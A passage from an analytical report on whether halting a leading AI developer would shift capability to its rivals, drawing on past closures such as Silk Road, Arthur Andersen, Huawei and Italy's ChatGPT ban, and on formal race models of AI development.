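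News coverage of kino.to's closure undid part of the gain. People who had never visited the site but clicked on these stories increased their visits to other piracy sites by about 35%, mainly after reading articles that named alternatives or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. Six months later, one established site and one new one, kinoX.to, each had about a third of the market, and 17 others shared the rest. Aguiar and colleagues expected this fragmentation to make the next round of enforcement more expensive. They found little sign that users had switched to legal video, and suspected that better and cheaper legal services would have attracted more of them.

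### Online drug markets

In October 2013 the FBI closed Silk Road, the first large drug market on the dark web, the part of the internet reached through anonymising software. Dealers came back quickly even though they faced long prison sentences, and Silk Road 2.0 opened about five weeks later. Kyle Soska and Nicolas Christin, in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (2015), estimated sales from buyers' reviews and found that total trade recovered within months and then exceeded its old level.

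*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) describes the same pattern across a series of closures. Trade dropped only temporarily, and users tended to move to whichever surviving market was biggest and already shared the most users with the old one. Users who moved had traded more than those who didn't, so counting lost users would overstate the trade lost to a closure.

Some successors set fewer limits on what could be sold. Silk Road's owner had banned stolen credit cards and other goods meant for fraud. AlphaBay, which opened in 2014 and grew to about ten times Silk Road's size, sold stolen identities, hacking tools and guns. It is unclear how much Silk Road's closure contributed to this, since stolen cards were sold online long before either site opened.

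In 2017 the Dutch police secretly took control of another market, Hansa, and ran it for a month while they collected buyers' addresses and sellers' messages. When US authorities closed AlphaBay in early July, its users moved to a surviving market, as users had before. New registrations at Hansa rose about eightfold. The police closed Hansa on 20 July.

Even then, much of the trade seems to have moved to other markets. *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (2019) found that forum posts about Dream Market, the largest survivor, peaked a week later. But Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh found signs in *Lost in the Dream?* (2018) that the Hansa operation had done more damage than the closure of AlphaBay. Sellers from Hansa more often started again under new identities, and so lost the ratings that had brought them customers. The police achieved this by making people afraid that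 the next market might also be a trap. A government could hardly use that method on the customers of a lawful company.

### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of five accounting firms that audited nearly all large US companies. Its staff had shredded documents about Enron, an energy company that collapsed in late 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. Prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies at the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

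The law requires listed companies to be audited, so nearly all of Andersen's audit work had to go to other firms. In *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), the US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, traced about 1,100 former Andersen clients that had changed auditor by the end of 2002. Almost nine in ten had gone to the other four big firms. Many kept the same audit staff, because whole Andersen teams moved to those firms. The replacement share was close to 1 in less than a year, so the effect on harm depended almost entirely on whether the new auditors were worse.

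Arthur Andersen's audits were probably no worse than its rivals'. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey, 2004) found that Andersen's large clients had not corrected their published accounts significantly more often than its rivals' clients had. Studies of Andersen's former clients after the firm's collapse disagree slightly. *After Enron* (Steven Cahan and Wei Zhang, 2006) found that they became more cautious than other companies in the accounting estimates that managers can use to make profits look better. Jennifer Blouin, Barbara Murray Grein and Brian Rountree compared clients that followed their Andersen team to a new firm with clients that broke with it, and found no general improvement in either group. Congress had also passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002, which put every auditor of listed companies under a new regulator. If audits did get better,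 that law is at least as good an explanation as the removal of one firm.

The closure also made the remaining four firms harder to punish. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors agreed to postpone charges in return for $456 million and outside supervision, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three large auditors. A government that removes one of a few AI developers could also find it harder to punish the next.

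### Huawei

The United States tried to cut off supplies to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, but did not try to close the company. In May 2019 the US government barred American companies from selling to Huawei without a licence. Huawei could still get chips of its own design from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, until the government extended the rule in 2020 to foreign factories that used American equipment. TSMC stopped deliveries that September.

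Huawei's phone business collapsed within a year. It shipped more phones than any other company in the second quarter of 2020, but by the same quarter of 2021 it was no longer in the world's top five. Apple, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo took many of its customers. Honor, Huawei's cheaper brand, also benefited. Huawei sold it to Chinese buyers in November 2020, and because the sanctions didn't cover the engineers and designs that left Huawei, Honor could buy American chips again. By 2022 it was one of the biggest phone sellers in China. Other chip designers took the capacity Huawei had used at TSMC's factories, and TSMC's revenue rose in 2021.

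Telecoms operators switched suppliers more slowly because they had thousands of masts to re-equip. The UK gave its operators until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks. Ericsson and Nokia gained business in countries that excluded Huawei, though Huawei remained the world's largest supplier, helped by its home market. The US government's stated worry was Chinese spying, so by its own standard Ericsson and Nokia were safer than Huawei, whereas the power-vacuum argument implies that replacements will be less safe.

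Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, but by 2024 it was back within 4% of its 2020 record. In August 2023 the company released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer also under US sanctions. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said that the company had replaced 13,000 components with Chinese ones in three years. Huawei also became China's main alternative to Nvidia for AI chips, although a US official told Congress in June 2025 that it could make no more than 200,000 of them that year, far fewer than Nvidia sold. China already wanted its own chip industry well before 2019, but the sanctions probably gave Chinese suppliers a large customer that had no choice but to buy from them and help them improve.

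### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Researchers have studied one ban on a leading AI product, which lasted four weeks. On 31 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The regulator acted after a report of a data breach that had exposed users' conversations and payment information, according to Privacy Laws & Business's *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. OpenAI itself then withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the decision, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

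On 12 April the Garante's notice *ChatGPT* (2023) gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet a list of conditions. ANSA (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI gave users more information and easier ways to exercise their rights. The regulator thus got changes before any rival had much chance to replace OpenAI.

Many Italians looked for a way round the ban. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, listed the 25 fastest-growing searches connected with ChatGPT. Eleven, the largest group, were about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a computer appear to be in another country. Another was for PizzaGPT, an Italian site that gave access to OpenAI's model. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without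 the ban. Compared with that estimate, searches for VPNs were about 52 percentage points higher on the first working day, and use of hard-to-block entry points to the anonymising network Tor was about 9% higher over the week. A search doesn't prove that somebody installed a VPN, though, and many employers forbid them.

The effect on work is less certain. All three of the main estimates use activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code:

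- In their first version, from April 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that users who listed an employer were about 50% less likely to release software on the first two business days. Releases are rare, however, and broader measures of output showed no clear change.
- Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that result with one from more than 36,000 users. They found no significant overall change in output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% *more* likely to produce something on the first two business days, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code.
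- Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban, and by 15.2% among the newest users.

The two later studies contradict each other about beginners. The Bonabi study deserves more weight because it covers the whole ban, while Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only four working days before the ban with four after it began. The weekly estimates in the Bonabi study are uneven, with clear drops only in the first and fourth weeks, and the evidence supports little more than a modest loss of output.

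The ban seems to have hindered financial analysts too. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. This suggests that not everyone got round the ban easily.

The ban is a flawed test of the power-vacuum argument because users had hardly any rivals to move to. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that the chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues disagreed, and the launch dates they give support them. Google did not open Bard to the EU until July 2023, and Anthropic did not launch Claude in Europe until May 2024. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, was available throughout. But Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that programmers switched to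 it, since output fell by similar amounts whether or not Copilot supported the programming language. Most of the known workarounds gave users access to OpenAI's own models.

Italy's ban did not interrupt OpenAI's research either. The company kept its staff, its computers and its customers in other countries, and it knew what it had to do to return. A halt to training would stop work on the next model but leave customers with the existing ones for a while. Researchers or investment might therefore move before customers did, and the Italian studies measured neither. Italy's later experience also suggests that one country may have only limited power over a foreign developer. A Rome court annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI in March 2026. *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (PPC Land, 2026) explains that the deciding issue was whether Italy had the authority to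 judge the company at all.

### What made replacement easier or harder

| Case | How much moved to rivals, and how fast | Were the successors worse? | Did rivals face the same rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster, 2001 | Nearly all, within weeks | Harder to control | In principle, but courts took until 2005 |
| Megaupload, 2012 | Unknown; some users moved to legal services | Several rivals became more cautious | Yes, and prosecution looked likely |
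| kino.to, 2011 | About two-thirds to three-quarters, within six months | Similar, but more numerous | Yes, with weak enforcement |
| Silk Road, 2013 | All or nearly all, within months | Some set fewer limits on use | Yes, but operators were hard to find |
| AlphaBay and Hansa, 2017 | Much of it, though some sellers lost their reputations | No clear difference | Yes, but operators were hard to find |
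| Arthur Andersen, 2002 | Nearly all, within a year | No, and perhaps slightly better | Yes, under a new law |
| Huawei, from 2019 | Most phone sales outside China within about two years; network equipment more slowly | Safer by Washington's standard in networks | No |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Very little, since few rivals were available | Not tested | Yes, under EU privacy law |

New firms took over only where entry was easy. A few people could set up a pirate site or a drug market, and kinoX.to had a third of its market within six months. Nobody built a new global accounting firm to replace Andersen, but the existing firms absorbed its clients, so high barriers to entry do little to keep business from shifting to rivals when a few strong ones can grow. Those rivals can grow even faster if the closed firm's staff join them.

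How quickly customers switched suppliers depended heavily on their circumstances. Drug buyers could move quickly because they needed only a new account, and Andersen's clients had to because they faced a legal deadline. Mobile operators had equipment installed on masts that would take years to replace, which gave governments time to influence what replaced it.

Without TSMC's chips, Huawei could not make competitive phones, and for about three years it had no good substitute. But because factory capacity was scarce, other companies were eager to take what Huawei gave up. If a government halted an AI developer and left its computers available to rent, it would presumably help the developer's rivals in the same way.

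The threat of enforcement deterred rivals most where they believed it. New drug markets kept replacing old ones, even though all were illegal, because their operators expected to stay hidden. Megaupload's competitors had known addresses and could expect to be next, so several gave up the business that Megaupload had lost. In auditing, the new regulator could inspect every firm that took Andersen's clients. This did not stop the clients from moving, but it made careless work riskier for their new auditors.

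## How quickly could rivals take over a halted developer's position?

The claim that capability would shift to rivals can mean two things. A rival might become the most capable developer simply because the leader has stopped, or it might become more capable than it would have been if the leader had carried on. Only the second adds capability to the world. If a rival overtakes the halted leader while developing at its usual pace, the replacement share for development is still 0. To raise that share, the rival needs something it would not otherwise have had, such as the leader's chips, staff, customers or investors.

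Which developer leads still matters somewhat, because the leader decides which precautions apply to the most capable model. A halted leader would lose its position quickly, because leads are short.

### How far apart the developers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also calculated that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. The order also depends on the task, as Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering. By November, newer models from the same two companies were at the top, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

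GPT-4 stayed in first place for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Some of those changes were between models from the same company. Globaia, which publishes charts of Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4's release, or about one every three to four months. Leaders therefore often lose first place without being halted.

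The gap to China is longer. Since 2023 every model at the frontier of the ECI has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Amodei similarly wrote that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the best US and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, as Caixin Global (2026) reported, but that could still be a gap of months because a small difference in scores can take a long time to close. Eight points on the ECI is only about 5% of the leading score, and at the recent pace it represents seven months of progress.

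Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also puts the gap at 8 points, which should mean seven months. The two figures probably differ because progress comes in jumps. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that you can date a follower's score by the frontier model just above it, the one just below it, or a line fitted through all the models, and that each method gives a different number of months. A fitted line is probably best for estimating how quickly rivals could catch up with a halted developer, because a halt interrupts a trend.

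The lag appears slightly longer in tests of hacking ability. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In October, Epoch estimated a gap of six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but still "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

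These figures compare only models that testers could access. A developer may have a stronger model in-house, in which case its lead is longer than the index shows.

### Chips and data centres

A halted developer's chips go to its rivals only if it gives them up. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing capacity from cloud companies under long contracts, and rivals can't use that capacity while Anthropic keeps paying for it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

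A halted developer would also have other uses for its chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing capacity as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic added that demand had historically exceeded capacity. A company in that position can stop a training run and use the chips to serve customers or do safety research, although Anthropic also warned that some leased equipment might not suit its needs.

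A sanction that left the developer unable to pay would free its chips, as the sanctions on Huawei freed capacity at TSMC. Epoch AI reports that demand for chips still exceeds supply, so other companies would probably take them quickly. Google supplies chips to Anthropic, owns part of the company and competes with it. It could use the returned capacity for its own models without signing a contract. Other rivals might need weeks or months to adapt their software, since Google's and Amazon's chips work differently from Nvidia's.

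Outsiders cannot easily tell which rival would be first to take over a halted developer's position. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 documents to trace how chips, money, models and staff move between organisations, but they warn that public documents leave out private deals.

Getting new chips is much slower than taking over existing ones. One company does almost 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and three make essentially all the high-bandwidth memory, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. A rival that suddenly gains many customers can't get these companies to double production in a few months. It can outbid other buyers, but that leaves fewer chips for them. Supply does grow a lot over a year or two, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been rising about 2.5-fold a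 year, by Epoch AI's count. The chips a halted developer holds would therefore become a smaller share of the world's total over time.

Doubling a developer's chips also probably less than doubles its research speed, because a team with twice as many computers doesn't have twice as many good ideas. Gan's model assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a developer with twice the chips works about 1.4 times as fast. The true figure could be higher or lower.

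Chinese developers would probably get few of the chips, because US export controls restrict what they can buy. Their own supply is also limited. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Some chips still get past the controls. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

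### Customers

Customers have many other developers to choose from. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index is about 1,150 for use of frontier models, roughly the same as for a market split equally among nine companies, compared with 8,100 for chip packaging.

If a halt only stops training, customers may stay until a rival's model is clearly better. If it withdraws the model they use, they have to switch at once. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% of businesses had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. To switch, a business has to rewrite instructions, repeat tests and negotiate new terms on data. Even so, Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending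 on models fell from 50% to 25% in two years without a halt.

Programmers who can switch models by editing a line of code move faster. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, published a study of its traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2025. Chinese open-weight models' share of that traffic rose from about 1% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to experiment, so large companies probably moved much less. But the figures show that a Chinese model running on American computers could replace an American one, perhaps without a Chinese company operating it.

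Taking on a halted developer's customers can slow a rival's research for a while, because serving them uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. If chips are scarce and the halted developer keeps its own, a rival that accepts many of these customers will have to raise prices, ration use or run fewer experiments. The rival's revenue goes up, but it has to wait for more chips before it can spend the money on computing power. The use of models can therefore move to rivals much faster than the ability to develop better ones.

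### Staff

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, had offered to put him in charge of a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Altman returned to OpenAI within five days of his dismissal, and the employees did not move to Microsoft as a group.

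If the OpenAI employees who signed the letter had gone to Microsoft, it might have replaced OpenAI almost completely. Microsoft was the only company that both ran the computers OpenAI used and had a licence to its models, so the researchers could have gone back to much the same work under a different employer. But the letter was also a bargaining move, and the signatories had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The letter is therefore better evidence of how quickly researchers can organise to leave together than of how many would have gone.

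Some customers got ready to leave as well. The Information reported that more than 100 of OpenAI's customers contacted Anthropic over that weekend.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, including two of its founders, and paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. Inflection wasn't a leading developer, but the deal showed that one company can take over another's team without buying the business.

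Researchers who start a new company need much longer. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and needed a little over three years to take first place from GPT-4. A halted developer's staff would therefore add most to rivals that already have chips and a strong model. Many of them could take a job at one, since California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining competitors.

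A developer that halts by choice can keep its staff. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic moved dozens of people to safety work around the time of its delay, many from the teams that train and run its models, and then moved more than 100 others. None of them became available to a rival.

### Investment and model weights

Investors can sell a listed company's shares in seconds, but rivals would gain only if they could later raise new money more cheaply. The only recent evidence is reassuring but thin. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay. They had fallen the week before, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, so some of this was a recovery. A six-week delay also matters much less to investors than an order to close. Even if rivals could raise more money, it would be of limited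 use to any that couldn't buy enough chips.

Model weights, a model's trained parameters, can move faster than a developer's other assets. A halted developer might license them, a government might seize them, or a thief might copy them. A Chinese developer seven months behind could close the gap in a day by stealing the leader's weights. The gain would be one-off, because the thief would still need the methods, chips and researchers to build the next model. It would also be temporary, because after seven months of normal progress elsewhere, the best Chinese model would be about as good as the halted leader's. Methods stay useful for longer, which is presumably why Anthropic plans to move more of its research, as well as its most sensitive models, onto highly restricted computers.

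### What followers lose when the leader stops

A halt can help rivals or leave them unaffected, but it can also slow them down, because followers learn from the leader. They see which methods work, hire people who have used them, and train their own models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. Amodei acknowledges in his November essay that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices but "also accelerates the field". This deserves some weight because it is an awkward admission for the head of a leading developer.

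In July 2026, Anthropic called for tighter export controls and claimed that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In February, it had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that is right, at least one follower thought the newest model was worth copying immediately. However, Anthropic wanted restrictions on its competitors, so it had little reason to understate distillation. Its figures also measure attempts to copy Claude, not how much the copying helped.

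Copying a stronger model can work far better than independent training by trial and error, at least for a smaller model. For its R1 paper of January 2025, DeepSeek trained a mid-sized model in two ways. The model solved 47% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition when it learned by trial and error, and about 73% when it learned from the outputs of R1, DeepSeek's own larger model. But DeepSeek also concluded that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more training by trial and error. An earlier paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023), found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but improved little on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover.

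Followers can also learn from a leader without any access to its outputs. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used model to reason at length before answering, and hid most of the reasoning. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities. DeepSeek had to work out the method largely for itself, but it knew from o1 that a method of this kind would work.

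The size of the Chinese lag is consistent with Chinese developers depending heavily on the leaders. The frontier has moved much faster since reasoning models arrived, at 14 ECI points a year compared with 6 for models that don't reason, but Chinese developers have stayed within 14 months of it with far less computing power. This is easier to explain if some of their progress comes from the leaders. Shared causes, such as published research and better chips, could also explain part of it. Nobody has measured what fraction of a follower's progress would disappear if the leaders stopped.

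A halt to a single developer would remove only some of this help. If Anthropic were halted, followers could copy OpenAI, and vice versa. They could also keep copying the halted developer's existing model while it stayed on sale. A halt would slow followers most if it covered all the leaders or withdrew the models being copied.

### A worked example

Suppose the leading developer stops releasing better models for six months. Its closest rival, also American, is two months behind. Before the halt, both improve at the same speed, about 1.2 ECI points a month, so months of normal progress are a convenient unit of capability.

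If nothing else changes, the rival catches up with the halted leader after two months and is four months ahead of it when the six-month halt ends. The rival would have reached that level without the halt, but the leader would still have been two months ahead of it. The halt therefore leaves the best model in the world two months less advanced than it would otherwise have been.

If the rival picks up enough of the leader's chips to have 50% more computing power for research from the first day, it works about 1.22 times as fast, on Gan's square-root assumption. It reaches the leader's old position after seven weeks and ends up 5.3 months past it. Only 1.3 months of that is capability shifted by the halt, because the rival would have made the rest of the progress anyway.

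Copying pulls the other way. Suppose that a quarter of the rival's speed came from learning from the leader, and that this help ends once it has drawn level. The quarter is a guess, but it shows how the two effects combine:

| What happens to the rival | When it takes first place | Its position after six months, compared with its own path without a halt | World's best model, compared with no halt |
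|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2.0 months | The same | 2.0 months behind |
| 50% more research computing | 1.6 months | 1.3 months ahead | 0.7 months behind |
| Loses a quarter of its speed after drawing level | 2.0 months | 1.0 month behind | 3.0 months behind |
| Both | 1.6 months | The same | 2.0 months behind |

The rival takes first place within two months in every row, but it gains capability from the halt in only one. The example holds the rival's effort constant, although the rival might speed up or slow down. It also leaves out research that the halted developer continues. During Anthropic's delay, smaller-scale research continued and was expected to recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A halt to pretraining also takes effect late, because the developer can still release models it has already trained.

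To put the frontier back on schedule by the end of the halt, the rival has to work at 1 + (its lag ÷ the length of the halt) times its normal speed. With a two-month lag and a six-month halt, that is 1.33 times its normal speed, which requires about 78% more computing power under the square-root assumption. If the halt lasts a year, 36% more is enough. A longer halt requires a smaller speedup because the rival has more time to recover the same two months.

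If every leading US developer stopped and the nearest rival was a Chinese developer seven months behind, six months of work at its normal speed would leave that rival a month short of the level at which the US developers stopped. After a year, it would be five months past that level. To catch up within six months to where the US developers would have been without the halt, it would need nearly five times its current computing power for research.

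## Do rivals speed up or slow down when one developer holds back?

When a leading developer stops, its rivals might slow down because they face less competition, or speed up because they now have a chance to take the lead. Their capabilities can therefore grow faster or slower than before even if no chips, staff or customers move to them. Formal models of how rivals respond can't predict what a real company will do, but they help show which facts matter.

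### The 2016 race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In it, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability level and chooses once how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone is 1 minus the winner's level of care.

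The teams also dislike losing, and the strength of this dislike is called *enmity* in the model. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe win as with its own. At 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams can see one another's capabilities, and the leader takes care *s* and is ahead by a gap *g*. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own care to just below *s* − *g*, which is then its chance of winning without a disaster. Overtaking is therefore worth just under *s* − *g* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − enmity). The second team gains by overtaking only if *s* is greater than *g* ÷ enmity, so the leader takes exactly that much care, up to the maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's care is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

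The formula from Armstrong and colleagues can be applied to a halt, though they did not study one. If the leader drops out, the danger depends on the gap between the second and third teams. With three teams at capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and the same enmity, removing the leader widens the gap between the top two teams from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 40%. If the second team is at 0.7 instead, removing the leader narrows the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 and doubles the chance of disaster. The model draws capabilities evenly from a range, so the two gaps are equal on average, and removing the leader does not change the average danger.

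Enmity is the more awkward part of the model for the power-vacuum argument. A developer has high enmity if it believes a rival's victory would be terrible, and it will give up more caution to stay ahead. If every developer believes this about the others, the belief itself makes the race more dangerous.

### When a reckless winner also loses

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about AI's future, challenged the comparison of AI development to an arms race in a May 2023 essay for Time. In a classic arms race, two countries can both spend heavily on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but a country that stops spending loses. Grace argued that with AI, the winner might be the AI itself, in which case hurrying could be the losing move.

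Her analogy is a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. One person realises that sprinting might break the ice, but reasons that Bob might sprint anyway and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob. The power-vacuum argument uses the same reasoning. The sprinter may be right about Bob, but his own running still adds to the strain on the ice.

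A developer may do better by holding back if coming second is valuable enough. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a developer and coming second is worth 50. If two developers race, each has an even chance of winning, but there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Racing is then worth 0.5 × 75 = 37.5. If one holds back, it will come second, but the risk falls to 20%, so holding back is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40. Now suppose coming second is worth only 10. Racing is worth 0.5 × 55 = 27.5 and holding back is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the developer races despite the danger.

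Grace's considerations include how much slowing down reduces the risk and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. She added that companies and the public value the outcomes differently. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the companies' researchers and investors do. A company might therefore race when the public would prefer it to come second.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, extended the argument to countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work. They concluded that such a race is in nobody's self-interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe, the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and cooperation is a workable alternative. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*,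 applied this to the United States and China. They argued that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right about China, a US halt is less dangerous than many American officials fear, though China's intentions could change if it saw a chance to lead.

Grace also said that how others respond matters, but neither the ice analogy nor the small example predicts their response.

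### Three developers and a prize

Li Gan, the economist whose work on computing power supplied the square-root assumption, modelled rivals' responses directly in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model has three identical developers, each of which divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan fixes safety research at 5%, and each developer chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers.

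The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that uses 50% of its computing power for research finishes in 18 months, and one that uses 25% finishes in about 22. The gap is only about four months because computing power doubles every six months, which makes up for much of the smaller share.

Having a powerful model and training a stronger one are both dangerous. Safety knowledge grows over time and reduces both dangers, so a slower developer is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the value of all three. At full speed, their combined risk of catastrophe is 75%.

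Developers hurry because there is a prize for commercial leadership, worth half of the industry's total value. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A developer that finishes a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, instead of a third.

Each developer then asks how much danger another month of delay would have to remove to be worth it. Gan measures this as cumulative hazard, *H*, the monthly danger added up over the whole race. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a risk of 75% is a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. When all the developers race at the same speed, each will accept another month only if it reduces the hazard by at least:

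*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, which reflects their impatience. *N* multiplies *r* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger. The second part is the incentive to win the prize. *κ* (0.075) measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning it, and *π* (0.5) is the prize's share of the industry's value. The total is about 8.3% a month, and 7.5 points of that come from the prize. Under a common rule, nobody can get ahead and the industry counts all of the danger, so the figure is only 0.25%.

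### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan then holds one developer at a lower research share and lets the other two adjust:

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe risk if only one holds back | Catastrophe risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

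In the last row, which is close to a halt, the rivals slow down too, from 50% to 35%, and total risk falls by 18 points. Only about four of those points come from the rivals' response and the rest come from the restrained developer, since risk would still have dropped to about 61% if the rivals had stayed at 50%.

The 6% risk, which makes unilateral restraint look weak by comparison, comes from a very demanding rule that lengthens the race from 18 months to 69. Under a common rule that may delay the finish by at most 12 months, the risk is 47%, much closer to the 57% that remains when one developer holds back alone.

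When one of three developers nearly drops out, the other two slow down, unless the prize is small compared with what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. They slow down because each now has almost an even chance of the prize instead of a third, and so would lose more in a catastrophe. But a contest between two even rivals is also closer, so a small head start changes the odds more. When the prize is small, this matters more than the added loss from a catastrophe, and the rivals speed up.

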